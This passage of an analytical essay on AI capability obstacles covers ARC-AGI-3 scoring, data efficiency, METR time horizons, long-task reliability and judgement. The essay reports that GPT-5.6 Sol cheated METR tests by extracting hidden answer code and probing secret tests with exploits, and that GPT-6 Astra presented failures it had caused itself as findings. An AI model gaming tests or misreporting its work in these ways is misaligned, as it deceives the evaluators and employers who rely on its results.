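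It is less clear how much of this was efficient learning. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could get around the puzzles' novelty. The developer has a model invent and solve new puzzles of the same kind, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the successful reasoning, and repeats this millions of times. The model then needs little or no adaptation on the real test. The foundation believes that something like this happened, on purpose or by accident. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the usual ARC colours but did not appear in the prompt.

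Systems with no pretraining give cleaner evidence. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It learned from about 1,000 puzzles, including the worked examples of the test puzzles, and scored 44% on the public test of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. An ordinary network can evidently learn a good deal from a thousand puzzles. People need no practice puzzles, although they come to the test with decades of experience looking at shapes.

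### ARC-AGI-3 and the counting of moves

The newest version, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The designers excluded numbers, letters and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the others in the set. In later levels, players have to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

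To measure how fast a player learns, the foundation counts moves. If a person needs h moves to complete a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)²

with a small bonus, up to a limit, for using fewer moves than the person. Later levels count for more. A model that completes everything in twice as many moves as people gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%, though in practice the testers stop it at five times.

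*VISTA* (2026) summarises the human study of 486 members of the public, who were not chosen for any special skill. Ten people tried each game for up to 30 minutes, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level. h is roughly the median among those who completed the level. So the claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that each game was solved by some of the people who tried it, though a typical person would score well below 100%.

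When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored under 1%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score by July was still only 7.78%, from GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores that the foundation published on 4 December for newer models. The columns show two set-ups, one in which Astra had only its own notes and one in which it kept its reasoning between moves.

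| Model | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

Squaring makes progress look more sudden than it is, because a model that went from four times the human number of moves to the same number would jump from 6% to 100%. But this is probably not the main reason for the leap in September. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people. At maximum effort, with its reasoning kept, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected the number of moves to keep distinguishing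 people from AI even after AI could finish the games.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objected that the higher score depended on OpenAI's software. It did, but the higher score still seems the fairer comparison with people, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking three moves ago and doesn't have to reconstruct it from notes. ARC Prize also describes nothing in the software that is specific to these games.

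Other harnesses do contain human ideas about how to play. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games, up from 13% with the same weights and no harness. But the public games are easier, and anyone can study them in advance. In an earlier trial that the foundation describes, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. By September, models needed less of this help. Astra built its own tools for each game when ARC Prize let it run code. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes and later added others for combat and for predicting patrols.

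The comparison still favours the model in some ways. It counts only moves, so a model can think as long as it likes before each one. The human players earned an extra $5 for each game they finished and nothing for saving moves, so they had good reason to press a key just to see what it did. Thinking also made Astra's best run expensive, at about $19,000 for 55 games, or around $340 a game, whereas the foundation paid people about $13 per game they attempted.

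More important, the score leaves out what the model learned before the first move. Chollet's definition takes earlier experience into account, so a model that has practised on thousands of similar games should get less credit for learning a new one quickly. The foundation keeps most of its games private and tries to exclude specially prepared systems from its official ranking, but outsiders can't see what leading models trained on. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore strong evidence that models can now learn a small, unfamiliar world from very few moves, but not that they acquired this ability efficiently.

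Success in the games also hasn't made models good at everything else. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score alongside users' complaints about the model's faults. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that Epoch AI gave six models, including these two, real tasks from its own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. ARC Prize points out that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

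### Efficient computation and efficient use of data

Rapid algorithmic progress might close the gap in pretraining soon. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If the need for data fell at that rate, a 100,000-fold gap would close in six to seven years.

But the estimate is about computation. Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. If a developer finds a way to get the same ability from a model with a twelfth of the parameters, trained on twice as many tokens, the computation falls to a sixth and the need for data doubles. Developers have often chosen smaller models trained on more data, because small models are cheaper to run. They also train small models on text that larger ones have written, which saves computation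 by using more data.

Some improvements reduce both data and computing, since a network that learns more from each token needs fewer tokens and fewer operations. But developers had less reason to look for ways to learn more from each token while text was plentiful, because they were trying to reduce computing time. The sixfold figure is therefore compatible with models needing much less data than before, the same amount, or more. Measuring progress on data would mean holding the amount of text fixed from year to year, as BabyLM does, but testing reasoning and knowledge as well as grammar.

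### When the gap matters

The gap may be harmless where data is plentiful, because a developer pretrains a model once and every copy benefits. Human doctors each have to go through medical school separately. If a billion people use a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the training data amounts to 10,000 tokens per user, which is less than a child hears in half a day.

Developers can also make data. In mathematics, programming and grid puzzles, they can generate unlimited problems and check the answers automatically. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that present reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough background knowledge of it and the field offers an exact check on answers. These conditions are a reasonable description of where synthetic data works. The paper also contrasts this with human reasoning, which it considers independent of knowledge of the field, but that overstates the difference,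 since a good lawyer can reason quite badly about medicine.

Psychotherapy is a good example of a field where generated data can't replace real data. Few real sessions are recorded, because patients expect privacy. A model can write a million imaginary sessions, but the imaginary patients' responses will reflect what the model has already learned about patients, and no program can check whether a real patient would have got better. Private negotiations and machines that only a few factories still use present the same problem. Data from robots is also scarce, and Patel's biologist has perhaps a few dozen slides to offer as examples.

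In such cases the model has to rely on what it can learn in context. ARC-AGI-3 is encouraging here, but a game reacts at once and in the same way every time, while a therapist may wait months for a result and then not know what caused it. Telling with reasonable confidence that one treatment helps 60% of patients and another 50% requires nearly 400 patients in each group, however capable the learner. People do useful work with far fewer cases because they already know a lot about other people, and models have also learned a lot about people from text. The gap therefore matters most where experienced people rely on knowledge that nobody has written down and that is too specialised for a developer to collect.

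Researchers can compare how many examples models and people need without first settling how people learn. They could give models and newcomers the same 5, 20 and 100 examples from many small workplaces, using material that could not have been in any model's training data, and compare how fast their error rates fall. If the models needed no more examples than the newcomers, the enormous amount of text that pretraining requires would matter mainly because of its cost.

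### How well the four tests fit

Optimists don't obviously underrate this difficulty. They assume that models need huge amounts of data, and their companies spend accordingly. On learning within a game, the test's designers were the ones who misjudged the pace of progress, because they had expected people to keep their lead over models. But optimists may underrate how many skills would each require separate data collection.

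A demonstration doesn't show whether a model practised on ten similar problems or ten million before solving the one in front of it. Chollet designed his puzzles to get around this, but models were then trained on similar puzzles, so success could again reflect extensive practice.

Whether the problem gets worse as the domain widens depends on transfer, meaning how much practice at one skill helps with others. Without transfer, every new skill needs its own practice environment, so the work grows with the number of skills, and rare skills never get an environment. Transfer reduces the work per skill. The 55 private games behind the official scores all work differently, and the best models now handle nearly all of them, which is evidence for transfer. But the games are all played on a grid, so a model could have become good at grid games without becoming good at learning in general.

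Learning in context has required less change of method than critics expected. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to almost 100% in less than six months, and the models that achieved this are still language models working from a context window. The need for large amounts of text in pretraining has lasted longer. The limited progress on BabyLM came mostly from new designs and training objectives, which suggests that a change of method could reduce this need. But the leading companies have had little reason to try while they could still buy or generate more data, so the fact that the need has lasted is weak evidence that it would be hard to reduce.

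## Finishing long tasks reliably

A model that can learn a small game in a few moves may still fail at a week's work, because a long task has many more steps that can go wrong. Small error rates compound, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. If it gets 99% right, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000.

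In 2023 Yann LeCun used this kind of calculation to argue that language models could not be reliable over long answers, since every token is another chance to go wrong. The calculation assumes that the model never repairs an error. If an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right also notices and fixes nine out of ten of its errors, it ends up with 99.99% of steps right, and its chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises to 90%.

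Correcting mistakes matters even more in longer tasks. If an author had a 99.9999% chance of getting each line of the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis right, and could never go back to fix an error, they would complete it about once in 24 million attempts. Such a proof is possible because Lean rejects faulty steps and the author can try again. Most office work has no equivalent of Lean, so a wrong figure in a spreadsheet may carry over into later reports.

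### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord turned this idea into a simple model of how agents fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. Its chance of success then declines like a radioactive substance:

S(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

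Here t is the length of the task and T₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The horizon for any other success rate p is T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5. If an agent has a horizon of 10 hours at 50%, then under the model its horizon is 3.2 hours at 80%, 1.5 hours at 90% and only 9 minutes at 99%. The 99% horizon would reach 10 hours after about six doublings. That would take over three and a half years if horizons double every seven months, as they did when Ord was writing, but less than two years at the latest reported doubling time of 3.6 months.

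A constant failure rate fitted the early data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks, which implies 80% success on 19-minute tasks. It actually reached 80% on 15-minute tasks. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes. He also noted that the data mixed people of different abilities, which would produce the same pattern.

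In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a second number, k, to the model:

S(t) = 0.5^((t / T₅₀)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The formula has these consequences for a worker with a 50% horizon of 10 hours:

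| | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Chance of finishing a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 9 minutes | 3.2 hours | 6% |
| k = 0.6 (agents) | 31 seconds | 1.5 hours | 20% |
| k = 0.37 (people) | 0.4 seconds | 28 minutes | 31% |

The 0.4-second figure is absurd, and comes from extrapolating a curve far beyond the tasks it was fitted to. Ord points out that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Much useful work requires 99% reliability, and nobody knows how long a task agents can complete that reliably.

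The failure rate can fall during a task even if agents don't become more careful. Some tasks are easier per minute than others, and an agent that is still on track after five hours probably has one of the easier ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides some evidence for this. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

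This pattern limits how much compounding errors can explain. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, four attempts would produce at least one success on 94% of tasks. But if the agent always fails a third of tasks, always completes another third and has a 50% chance on the rest, four attempts raise the share of tasks with a success from 50% to only about 65%. The agent presumably lacks something it needs for the tasks it always fails, and more careful work at each step might not supply it.

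### METR's curve and its slope

METR bases its horizons on about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do many of them and averages the times of those who succeed. For other tasks it relies on estimates. Each agent attempts each task several times, and METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

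METR chooses the two numbers h and β for each model separately, so as to make the observed successes and failures as probable as possible. (Tasks that closely resemble one another count for less.) When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the length at which a model succeeds with probability p gives

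horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, so two models with the same 50% horizon can differ greatly in reliability. If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 6 hours for a slope of 2, 3 hours for a slope of 1, and 1.2 hours for a slope of 0.6. The last case is close to what METR found for Claude Opus 4.6. Under Ord's original model, its 80% horizon would have been nearly 4 hours.

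The slope of the curve is hard to estimate because a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten it. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although these results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Without the easy failures, the fitted curve could be much steeper, and a steeper curve reaches 50% at a shorter task length. Other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. Anyone who compares horizons from different sources therefore has to know the success rate and how the analyst fitted the curve.

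### From one hour to a working week

METR's original measurements, published in March 2025, showed the longest horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. In early 2026 METR replaced some tasks and added others, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. These are the 50% horizons of some leading models on the revised tasks:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
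|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 |

The new tasks changed the estimates considerably. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new set is better, but the change shows how much the trend depends on the choice of tasks.

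The intervals widen towards the bottom because few of the tasks were hard enough for the later models. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks had times from people who had done them, and no task took more than 30 hours. When METR left out the tasks that anyone can find online, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because this removed a handful of machine-learning tasks on which it had done extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

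Cheating makes it harder to measure how reliably models finish long tasks. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model tested under the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. An employer who gave a model a long assignment would have the same difficulty, because work can pass the agreed checks without being what the employer wanted.

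METR published a new set of tasks in November. It includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at METR's usual 50% success rate, and that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

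That fits the earlier figures. The rise from 5.3 hours to 40 is a little under three doublings in about ten months. Forecasters who expected a slower rise, including Ajeya Cotra in January, were wrong on this measure.

The growth rate is also more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. If METR's human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the growth rate would be unchanged because all the horizons would be scaled equally. An error that grew with task length could make the true doubling time different from the estimate, for example if METR's most skilled people did the hardest tasks.

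Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from the data how human time converts into difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that could do 2-minute tasks was not far from doing 30-minute ones. Moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours was much harder, although both are roughly tenfold increases. This casts some doubt on what the doublings up to early 2025 meant. It doesn't explain away the recent ones, because the best models have been past the 30-minute mark since then.

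### Shorter horizons inside the companies

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI used this term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Figures that OpenAI published in November were more modest. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), they show how often agents completed the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated to them without anyone stepping in:

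| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last two rows are rough estimates from METR's formula, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths for the two groups. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than the ones OpenAI reported. By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, so the curve flattened as it shifted.

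The writer Ramez Naam thinks such data discredits the usual forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares 80% horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google with an estimate of where METR's trend should have been by September. That estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the OpenAI horizon and 177 times the Google one. The two companies' horizons must therefore be about 12 minutes and 9 minutes, fairly close to the rough calculation above.

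But the 26.7-hour figure comes from converting scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks into horizons, not from a METR measurement, and it looks too high. With the slope that Opus 4.6 had, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, and the gap with OpenAI would be about 20-fold. Naam's other comparison, which matches the estimates to the models the companies were using, gives ratios of 33 and 41 and is probably closer to the truth.

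Even a 20-fold gap is far larger than the two- to threefold gap the forecaster at Redwood Research expected. Part of it exists because the two sides count different things.

METR's human times come from people new to the task, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so work that would take a newcomer a day may take them an hour. In METR's original 2025 paper, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same issues. A difference of that size could explain most of the gap at 50%.

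Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible to complete as described. This has little effect on a 50% horizon but a large one on an 80% horizon. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to succeed on 80% overall. If 20% were impossible, it would have to complete all the rest. Researchers may also step in to save time on a task that the agent would eventually have finished.

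Neither difference fully explains why the 80% horizon grew so slowly. A fixed difference in familiarity would shorten every horizon without changing the growth rate. A fixed share of impossible tasks could slow the growth of the 80% horizon, but only if agents' success rate on short tasks was already near the maximum those impossible tasks allow. More likely, the mix of tasks changed. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder work, which would hide some of the progress. Researchers may also get better at picking suitable tasks, which would exaggerate it.

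The mix of tasks matters because success rates vary widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model. If researchers split their requests equally between the two, the overall success rate would be 52%. If checks rose to 70% of requests, the rate would be 63% without any improvement in the agents.

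OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite the failures. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices. Delegating makes sense if checking the work is much quicker than doing it. Suppose a task would take a person T hours and checking the agent's result takes a fraction v of that. If the agent succeeds with probability p and the person redoes every failure from scratch, the expected human time is vT + (1 − p)T, so delegating saves time when p is greater than v. At a success rate of 46%, checking must take less than 46% as long as doing the task. But a person who checks several long tasks a day still does much of the work, so a low success rate limits how much one person can delegate.

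### Code that gets harder to change

Most of these measurements end when a task is complete. In real software projects, developers have to keep changing the same code, and a shortcut that passes today's tests may cause problems later.

Orlanski and colleagues (2026) designed *SlopCodeBench* to measure this. In each of its 20 problems, the agent writes a program, then has to extend its own code as new requirements arrive in stages. The requirements don't specify how to organise the program, so a bad decision at the start makes later stages harder.

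None of the 11 models tested solved a problem from beginning to end. The best model passed all the tests at about 17% of the stages. The researchers also measured verbosity, the share of redundant or duplicated code, and "structural erosion", how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in a few oversized functions. Verbosity increased in about 90% of runs and erosion in 80%. In a sample of open-source projects maintained by people, both stayed roughly level over time. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the agents' initial code, but it still deteriorated afterwards.

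Duplication makes later changes harder. If an agent has copied a discount rule into six places, the next change to that rule requires finding all six, and a missed copy may cause no visible error for weeks. The agent has to know what its change affects, but its earlier copying has made this harder to see, both for itself and for anyone who inherits the project.

The models date from before autumn 2026, so the low scores are probably out of date. The deterioration is more informative than the scores. Training on separate tasks with automatic tests rewards code that passes now, whether or not it will be easy to change later. Developers could fix this with existing methods by training models on sequences of changes and rewarding success at the last one. Such training would cost more, because each attempt would take many times as long and produce only slightly more feedback.

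### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to ordinary paid work. It tested agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken the original freelancer about 11 hours. Human judges decided whether a client would find the agent's result at least as good as the professional's.

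In October 2025 the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 managed it on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were only slightly older, managed about 21%.

This is the best evidence that progress on long tasks extends beyond code with automatic tests. The index covers many kinds of work, people judge the results, and the success rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. But a project can fail for reasons unrelated to its length. An agent that can't tell whether an animation looks natural will fail even at a ten-second clip, so improvements in handling images and video may account for part of the rise.

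A freelance project also comes with a written brief and all the necessary files, much like METR's tasks. An employee more often gets only some of the instructions and must find out the rest. A client who hires an agent with a 41% success rate still has to check every result, since the index doesn't measure whether the agent can detect its failed projects.

### An obstacle in some of the tests

Demonstrations hide unreliability better than almost any other weakness. A video of an agent building a working program in an hour looks the same whether the agent succeeds nine times out of ten or once in ten. Careful measurements also hide unreliability to some extent when they report the 50% horizon, the length of task an agent completes half the time. METR prefers this measure because it is the easiest to estimate, but work such as accounting requires a much higher success rate.

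Optimists correctly expected METR's time horizons to grow, and often underestimated the growth. They have probably also underestimated the gap between those horizons and dependable work in a real organisation. The *AI 2027* scenario's implied 80% horizons were more than 100 times as long as the ones Naam took from OpenAI and Google. The mismatch in units explains some of that difference, but only a very large mismatch could explain all of it.

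It is less clear whether the difficulty grows as the domain widens, because a longer task isn't necessarily a broader one. Length alone seems less harmful than it would be if the chance of failure were the same at every step, since failure rates fall as a task goes on. Breadth is more harmful. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. In SlopCodeBench, each new requirement had to fit with all the earlier ones, and the code got worse as requirements accumulated, which is closer to the way frame axioms multiplied.

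The case that finishing long tasks reliably requires a change of method is weak at present. Horizons went from one hour to about forty in under two years through better training and better tools, and the agents are still language models. Hamilton's estimates of k stayed near 0.6 while models improved, so progress up to early 2026 mostly shifted the whole curve towards longer tasks. If that continues, the 80% and 99% horizons will follow the 50% horizon after a delay. The main reason for doubt is OpenAI's figures for October, which suggest that the curve is getting flatter. OpenAI could test this by giving each new model the same set of past research tasks, including short ones but leaving out any that its own staff could not complete. If the 50% horizon on those tasks kept doubling while the 80% horizon stayed at a quarter of an hour, reliability would look much more like a separate problem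 that longer horizons don't solve.

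## Judgement where success cannot be checked

Most of the evidence that agents can finish long tasks comes from work with a definite result, such as a program that passes its tests. Much human work has no such result, or none for years. A researcher chooses which question to work on for the next year, and an editor decides whether an argument is strong enough to publish. An accountant decides to phone about one odd payment and not about twenty others. Judgement means making such choices well when nothing available at the time can show which choice is right.

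Weak judgement on tasks where success cannot be checked may be the obstacle most like the frame problem, because of how developers make and measure progress. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a program that can mark answers, and so do benchmarks that are easy to run. This requirement therefore determines both which skills models practise and which they demonstrate in public. A weakness in other kinds of work could last for years without lowering the benchmark scores that get the most attention.

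Recent progress seems to be concentrated where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI found faster improvement on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and warns that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. Another measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Developers have not focused on its set-up in training, but it also has too little early data to show a change clearly.

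Understanding AI similarly notes that METR's time-horizon test, like most benchmarks, consists of well-defined, self-contained tasks. Naam calls this a selection bias. Even in programming, automatic tests miss many flaws. In a 2025 follow-up by METR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks from open-source projects, but none of the work that METR's reviewers examined was good enough to merge without changes.

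### METR's two judgement tasks

METR's November update on how well models can do AI research included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of what AI systems can do, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments.

METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But according to the same account, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are hard to reconcile. The bar may have been lower than actual usefulness, or the verdict on usefulness may mostly concern older models. Models seem to have improved at the task within a year, but calling their evaluations borderline useful would probably be generous.

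Newsroom America doesn't give the number of designs, so it's unclear how much a count of zero proves. If METR scored ten, a model whose designs were useful a quarter of the time would have a 6% chance of producing no useful ones. If METR scored 100, zero would rule out a rate much above 3%. Newsroom America also gives no figure for designs by people. METR specialises in evaluations, so its staff might reject most of what other researchers proposed too.

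Models did worse than humans on the philosophy task. Nobody can look up how good a philosophical argument is, so METR presumably had to treat some people's opinions as the standard. A model or person with unusual but defensible views would lose points on such a test. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

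### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own employees regularly do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes five categories of work, including designing graphics and planning research projects. Each task has a rubric that lists what Epoch AI would expect of an employee. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it. In November Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and again none met the standard, even though the first two lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

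The models were better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token budgets too low when testing other models, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models. An automatic test might well have passed the experiment, because the software had done what Astra told it to do, but a careful researcher would have asked why so many answers were blank.

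Fable 5.1 had trouble deciding what to leave out. Epoch AI asked it for a graphic and gave it many examples of its house style, but the model included too much information. A human designer given the same task produced a clean, simple chart.

Scientists who use agents report something similar in OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), a field report on modernising research software for genomics and other fields. The Decoder describes case studies in which agents did well-defined jobs quickly but couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct. In one, a rewritten genomics program took 27 seconds for a job that had taken 1,610, and was also more accurate. But agents often presented faulty code with full confidence.

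A score of 65% is a poor guide to how soon models will do acceptable work. Suppose a task has ten rubric items and a model meets each independently 65% of the time. It will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. If it meets each item 90% of the time, it will meet all ten 35% of the time, and at 98% per item, this rises to 82%. Acceptable work could therefore go from rare to common quite suddenly. But Hong and colleagues suspect that models are meeting the easier items. For example, models can suggest a promising direction but struggle to turn it into an experiment that someone could run. If they are right, the remaining items may take most of the effort, as Bar-Hillel warned about machine translation.

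The test also loses its easy tasks over time. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. This is sensible if the aim is to find what models still can't do, but an average score that stays flat could then hide real progress.

### What OpenAI's researchers keep for themselves

OpenAI's researchers delegate a lot of work to agents but still make the main choices. In September OpenAI wrote that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. The company found that its agents' output grew in every type of work between January and August, but high-level planning was still a very small share of it.

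That fraction is measured in tokens, which makes planning look less important than it is. An agent may need 50,000 tokens to write a program and one sentence to recommend dropping the project. Researchers may also do the planning themselves because they enjoy it or because they are responsible for the result, so the low fraction doesn't prove that agents plan badly.

OpenAI's success rates are limited evidence about judgement. The September figures cover only tasks for which the company could establish what had happened, and it would usually take months to establish whether an agent had picked a good research question. Even among the scored tasks, more than half of the successes on those lasting four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

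In November OpenAI again described its agents' performance as uneven, but their strengths and weaknesses don't neatly match the division between checkable and uncheckable work. In the figures Udinmwen reports, the agents did far better at checks on training runs, which take some judgement about what looks wrong, than at complex inference coding, where an engineer can measure whether the program is fast and gives the right output. Checkable work can evidently be very hard, so poor performance on real tasks doesn't by itself show that judgement is the cause.

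Weak judgement is compatible with much faster research, up to a point. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. If judgement takes a fraction j of their time and agents make everything else k times faster, their overall speed-up is

1 / (j + (1 − j)/k)

If judgement takes up 20% of researchers' work (j) and agents make the rest 10 times as fast (k), researchers work 3.6 times as fast overall. However large k becomes, the overall speedup stays below 5. Mowshowitz stresses that METR saw no clear bottleneck ahead at Anthropic. That is reassuring for people who expect research to keep accelerating, but while people supply the judgement, the limit it places on research speed may not show until agents have taken over most of the other work.

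### Whether a trained grader can replace a checker

Optimists can reply that developers don't need a perfect checker. They already train models on work that no program can mark, by having people compare pairs of answers. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the standard formula for the probability that people will prefer answer A to answer B is

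1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance. The main model then trains to produce answers with high scores.

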